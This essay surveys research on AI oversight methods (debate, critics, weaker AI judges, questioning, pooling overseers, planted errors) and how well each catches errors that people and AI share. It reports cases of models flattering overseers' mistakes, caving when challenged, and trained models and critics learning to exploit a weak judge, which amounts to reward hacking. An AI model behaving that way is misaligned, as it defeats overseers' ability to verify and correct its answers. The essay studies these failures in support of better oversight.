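Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. After a first answer, they either followed a three-round debate between two instances of GPT-4o or heard a single instance argue for a randomly assigned side. They could question the AI in both cases. In 90 of the single-adviser sessions, the AI argued for a wrong answer that the person already held. These sessions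 come close to directly measuring how often people catch an error that they and the AI share.

| What the person heard | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for the person's answer | 19% | 10% |
| One AI arguing against it | 75% | 51% |
| A debate | 45% | 15% |

The debate figures follow from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues report for first answers, final answers and changes of answer.

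People corrected only 19% of their errors when the AI argued for those errors, and they abandoned 10% of their right answers. These rates are close to the 21% and 12% calculated for a novice when the AI's agreement lowers their threshold by one standard deviation. With 90 sessions, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. It seems to vary between groups, since people with mainstream views corrected 4 of 43 such errors and sceptics corrected 13 of 47. The AI was also more persistent than an assistant that simply agrees, and it argued from sources it could cite.

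Debate more than doubled the rate at which people corrected their errors, and they lost few extra right answers. Under the bell-curve model, people's d′ was about 0.4 when a single AI agreed with them and about 0.9 after a debate, so debate made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as more willing to change their minds. An adviser that always contradicted people would correct more of their errors, but they would also lose half their right answers.

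*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used two instances of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, as debaters. They debated scientific and technological developments that many people are mistaken about. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed, for example, will probably misjudge a claim about American policy towards them. Of 92 people who read a debate, 41% were right beforehand and 58% afterwards. They corrected 19 of 54 wrong answers and abandoned 4 of 38 right ones, which again implies a d′ of about 0.9.

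Another 80 people questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned side. They corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers but abandoned 18 of 41 right ones, so their accuracy did not improve. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, more than it did after a debate.

Debate left most errors uncorrected in both experiments. In Carro and colleagues' study, 44% of the people who began with a false general belief about the topic answered correctly after the debate, up from 20%. The others presumably found the debater who argued for their view more convincing, or did not follow the argument.

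Both experiments also compared debate with an adviser designed to be wrong about half the time. Ordinary models are right more often, which makes open consultancy harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. If a model is right 90% of the time, accepting all its answers gives 90% accuracy, well above what judges achieved in either debate experiment. Accepting everything catches no errors, but letting such judges overrule the model would introduce more errors than it removed. Developers might do better to use debate to select answers for an expert to examine.

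Debate should work better when a model is flattering the overseer's mistake than when it happens to share that mistake. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior views, though it tested this only with AI judges. If flattery has displaced a right answer, the debater assigned to defend that answer has this advantage, because it is arguing for what the model would otherwise have said. But when the model shares the overseer's misconception, the debater defending the error has the advantage.

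### Critics, and weaker AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so a developer might ask an older, weaker model to judge a newer one. The evidence on whether debate helps such a judge is mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argued about a story the judge could not read, and human judges did better than AI judges under every method tested. Rahman and colleagues found the reverse with COVID-19 claims. After a debate, AI judges instructed to imitate the human participants were right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for people.

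Carro and colleagues found that reading debates helped some models but not others. When the models were not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief, to imitate an overseer with a misconception. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%. Some of these failures may reflect good role-playing rather than bad judgement, because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

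In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic of equal ability said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the model that produced the solution.

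The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the judge endorsed wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right solutions about as often as before. In each of these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims against the problem. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds, a critic that shares the judge's misconception will be of little use, however well it argues.

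Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit of a debate with less work. Elasky and colleagues also summarise earlier research in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics sometimes invented problems, which would lead a trusting overseer to reject correct answers. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

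An oversight method that works at first may stop working when developers train models on its results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, and the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model rewarded for answers that were actually correct.

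The critic earned a reward for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and it soon learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, though Kenton and colleagues note that a critic may need more space to explain a subtle mistake. A length limit also doesn't address other biases. A judge with a misconception may reject a true objection and accept a false one, and training would then reward the critic for the false one.

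### A critic who knows what the overseer thinks

If a critic can see that the overseer agrees with an answer, it might withhold an objection for the same reason that an assistant endorses the overseer's mistake. In Elasky and colleagues' design, the critic was free to agree with the solution, so a sycophantic critic could withhold its objections. Critics with an assigned side have to argue it, but they can choose arguments that appeal to the particular overseer.

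There is little evidence on this question. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models that could choose a side very rarely argued against their own prior view when the judge had no assigned persona. This suggests that models do not misrepresent their views at random, but we can infer little from it about what they do when they know which answer the judge favours. Rahman and colleagues compared debaters who knew the judge's background and beliefs with debaters who did not. Their AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had this knowledge and 77.3% when they did not, so it did not visibly reduce accuracy. But all the debaters had assigned sides, so they could not switch to the answer the judge favoured, which is the kind of sycophancy that matters most for shared errors.

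Developers can avoid the question by not telling the critic what the overseer thinks. This has little downside when the critic only has to assess an answer. It is harder in a conversation, where the overseer's questions may reveal their opinion.

### Questioning the model

An overseer can also act as the critic and look for contradictions in what the model says. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong when asked directly. Seventy-two participants reached the right answer. After reading their conversations, the researchers concluded that 40 of them had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from what the model told them. In 20 other cases, the model had given the right answer this time. Skilful questioning therefore exposed about 21% of the model's errors, and the researchers had advised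 participants on how to do it.

People are less likely to question a model this way when it agrees with them, because they are less suspicious. Another problem is that models give way when challenged. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fabricated, then told them they were wrong and the opposite was true. Depending on the model, they abandoned a right answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

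Models abandoned right answers about three times as often as they corrected wrong ones. The size of the effect is uncertain, because these changes imply an average drop in accuracy of about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports only 6.3. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and most were initially not much better than chance at the task. But the experiment illustrates why an overseer shouldn't assume a model was wrong because it changed its answer. A person who wrongly believes that a random forest is underfitting could talk a model out of the correct diagnosis, then count its new answer as support.

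### Pooling several overseers

Developers often collect several judgements of the same output. Suppose five overseers each catch 31% of shared errors, the rate calculated earlier for a fairly good monitor whose threshold has fallen by one standard deviation. Each rejects about 7% of right answers. If their judgements are independent, the group's rates depend heavily on how many objections it takes to reject an answer.

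| Objections needed | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five (a majority) | 18% | 0.3% |
| Two of five | 49% | 4% |
| One of five | 84% | 29% |

A majority vote catches fewer of these errors than a single overseer does, because most overseers miss each error and usually outvote those who notice it. Rejecting an answer when any one overseer objects catches 84% of the errors but also rejects 29% of right answers. Requiring two objections is a useful compromise, since it catches more errors than one overseer does and rejects fewer right answers. A developer who sends disputed answers to an expert, instead of discarding them, can reasonably act on a single objection.

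These figures assume that the overseers' doubts are independent, which they aren't if the overseers share misconceptions. In the extreme case, all five doubt the same answers, so every rule catches 31% of errors and rejects 7% of right answers, the same as a single overseer.

An average can mislead even in a less extreme example. Suppose that half of the errors are popular misconceptions, which each overseer catches 10% of the time, and the other half are unusual mistakes, which each catches 52% of the time. The average is still 31%, but a majority vote catches only 1% of the popular misconceptions, and flagging an answer whenever any overseer objects catches only 41% of them. Adding more overseers with the same background would further reduce the share of these misconceptions that a majority vote catches.

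Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of people who had read the same debate, in groups of three. When most members of a group had started with the false general belief, the group's majority vote after the debate was right 42% of the time, compared with 83% for the other groups. Giving more weight to confident members raised the misinformed groups' accuracy only to 44%. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not help either. Among 127 participants who did this, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

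Discussion among AI judges can spread a mistake. In one experiment, researchers set up panels of seven judges and gave four of them one general belief and three the opposite. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer in 17% of cases, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer in only 9%. In panels that combined different models and personas, the figures were 11% and 28%. Variety seems to have helped, though it's unclear from this experiment whether the models or the personas were responsible.

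Developers who pool overseers should look for people who would make different mistakes, which may mean people with different training. They should also collect each person's judgement before any discussion and record minority objections. When a misconception is common, a single dissenting judgement may be the only sign of the error.

### Simple safeguards

The most direct protection against flattery is to hide the overseer's opinion from the model. In the earlier example of an AI that echoes people in 30% of cases, this would reduce the shared errors in 100 questions from 15 to about four. If the AI tends to make the same mistakes as people, as many as ten might remain. Overseers still need a way to find these remaining errors. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 couldn't see participants' opinions because it wrote its answers before they saw the questions, but participants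 still didn't catch enough of its errors to do better than simply deferring to it.

An overseer who has told a model their opinion can start a new conversation and ask again, this time stating the opposite opinion. Suppose an AI echoes whatever view it hears on 30 of 100 questions and answers the other 70 independently. Asked twice, it will contradict itself on those 30, and the overseer can set them aside. About three shared errors will remain among the other 70. Real models also change answers for no good reason, as they did when Jittham asked whether they were sure. The overseer should therefore take a changed answer as a reason to look elsewhere for the answer, not as evidence for either version. Jittham's experiment shows that a model can fail this kind of challenge, but it did not test whether the procedure helps people catch errors. Like asking neutrally, asking twice can't expose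 a misconception that the model shares with the overseer.

Prompts to reflect have better experimental support, though as an aid to learning rather than oversight. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, some people practising fractions saw messages about how much help they had requested from an AI and what this might mean for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer, and raised by about half the odds that they would answer questions correctly in a later test without AI. Offering points for working unaided had no detectable effect. The study did not test whether such messages would help an overseer spot a mistake in an AI's answer.

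A message such as "Are you sure this is right?" might make overseers more cautious without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which is worthwhile only if they were accepting answers too readily. Reminders to check specific points are not reliably better. In the first wave of Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants who received such reminders, in the form of research questions written by GPT-4, did slightly worse than those who didn't.

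Another safeguard is to have overseers record their own answer before they see the AI's. This prevents them from adopting the AI's answer and later believing it was their own, and it makes disagreements visible. It does little directly about errors that the overseer and the AI share. If the AI gives the same wrong answer, the overseer may even feel surer of it. Participants in all the experiments on debate and research described above recorded a first judgement, but the researchers did this to measure changes of opinion and did not compare them with people who skipped this step.

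Recorded answers are more useful when combined with planted errors. Developers could mix outputs with known mistakes into an overseer's work and count how many the overseer rejects. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with flawed solutions in which experts have marked or described the errors. The paper tests how well AI models find these errors, but not whether planting them improves human oversight.

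Planted errors chosen by experts would mostly be mistakes that the overseer doesn't share, so they would overstate the catch rate. A developer could instead ask overseers some questions with known answers and later show them an AI endorsing the ones they got wrong. This would measure the catch rate for shared errors, provided that overseers didn't learn the right answers in between, but it would take many questions. If an overseer's true catch rate is 31%, an estimate from 20 such errors has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 errors has a margin of about nine. Developers would therefore learn more about groups of overseers than about individuals. They would also need to include enough right answers to identify overseers who object to everything.
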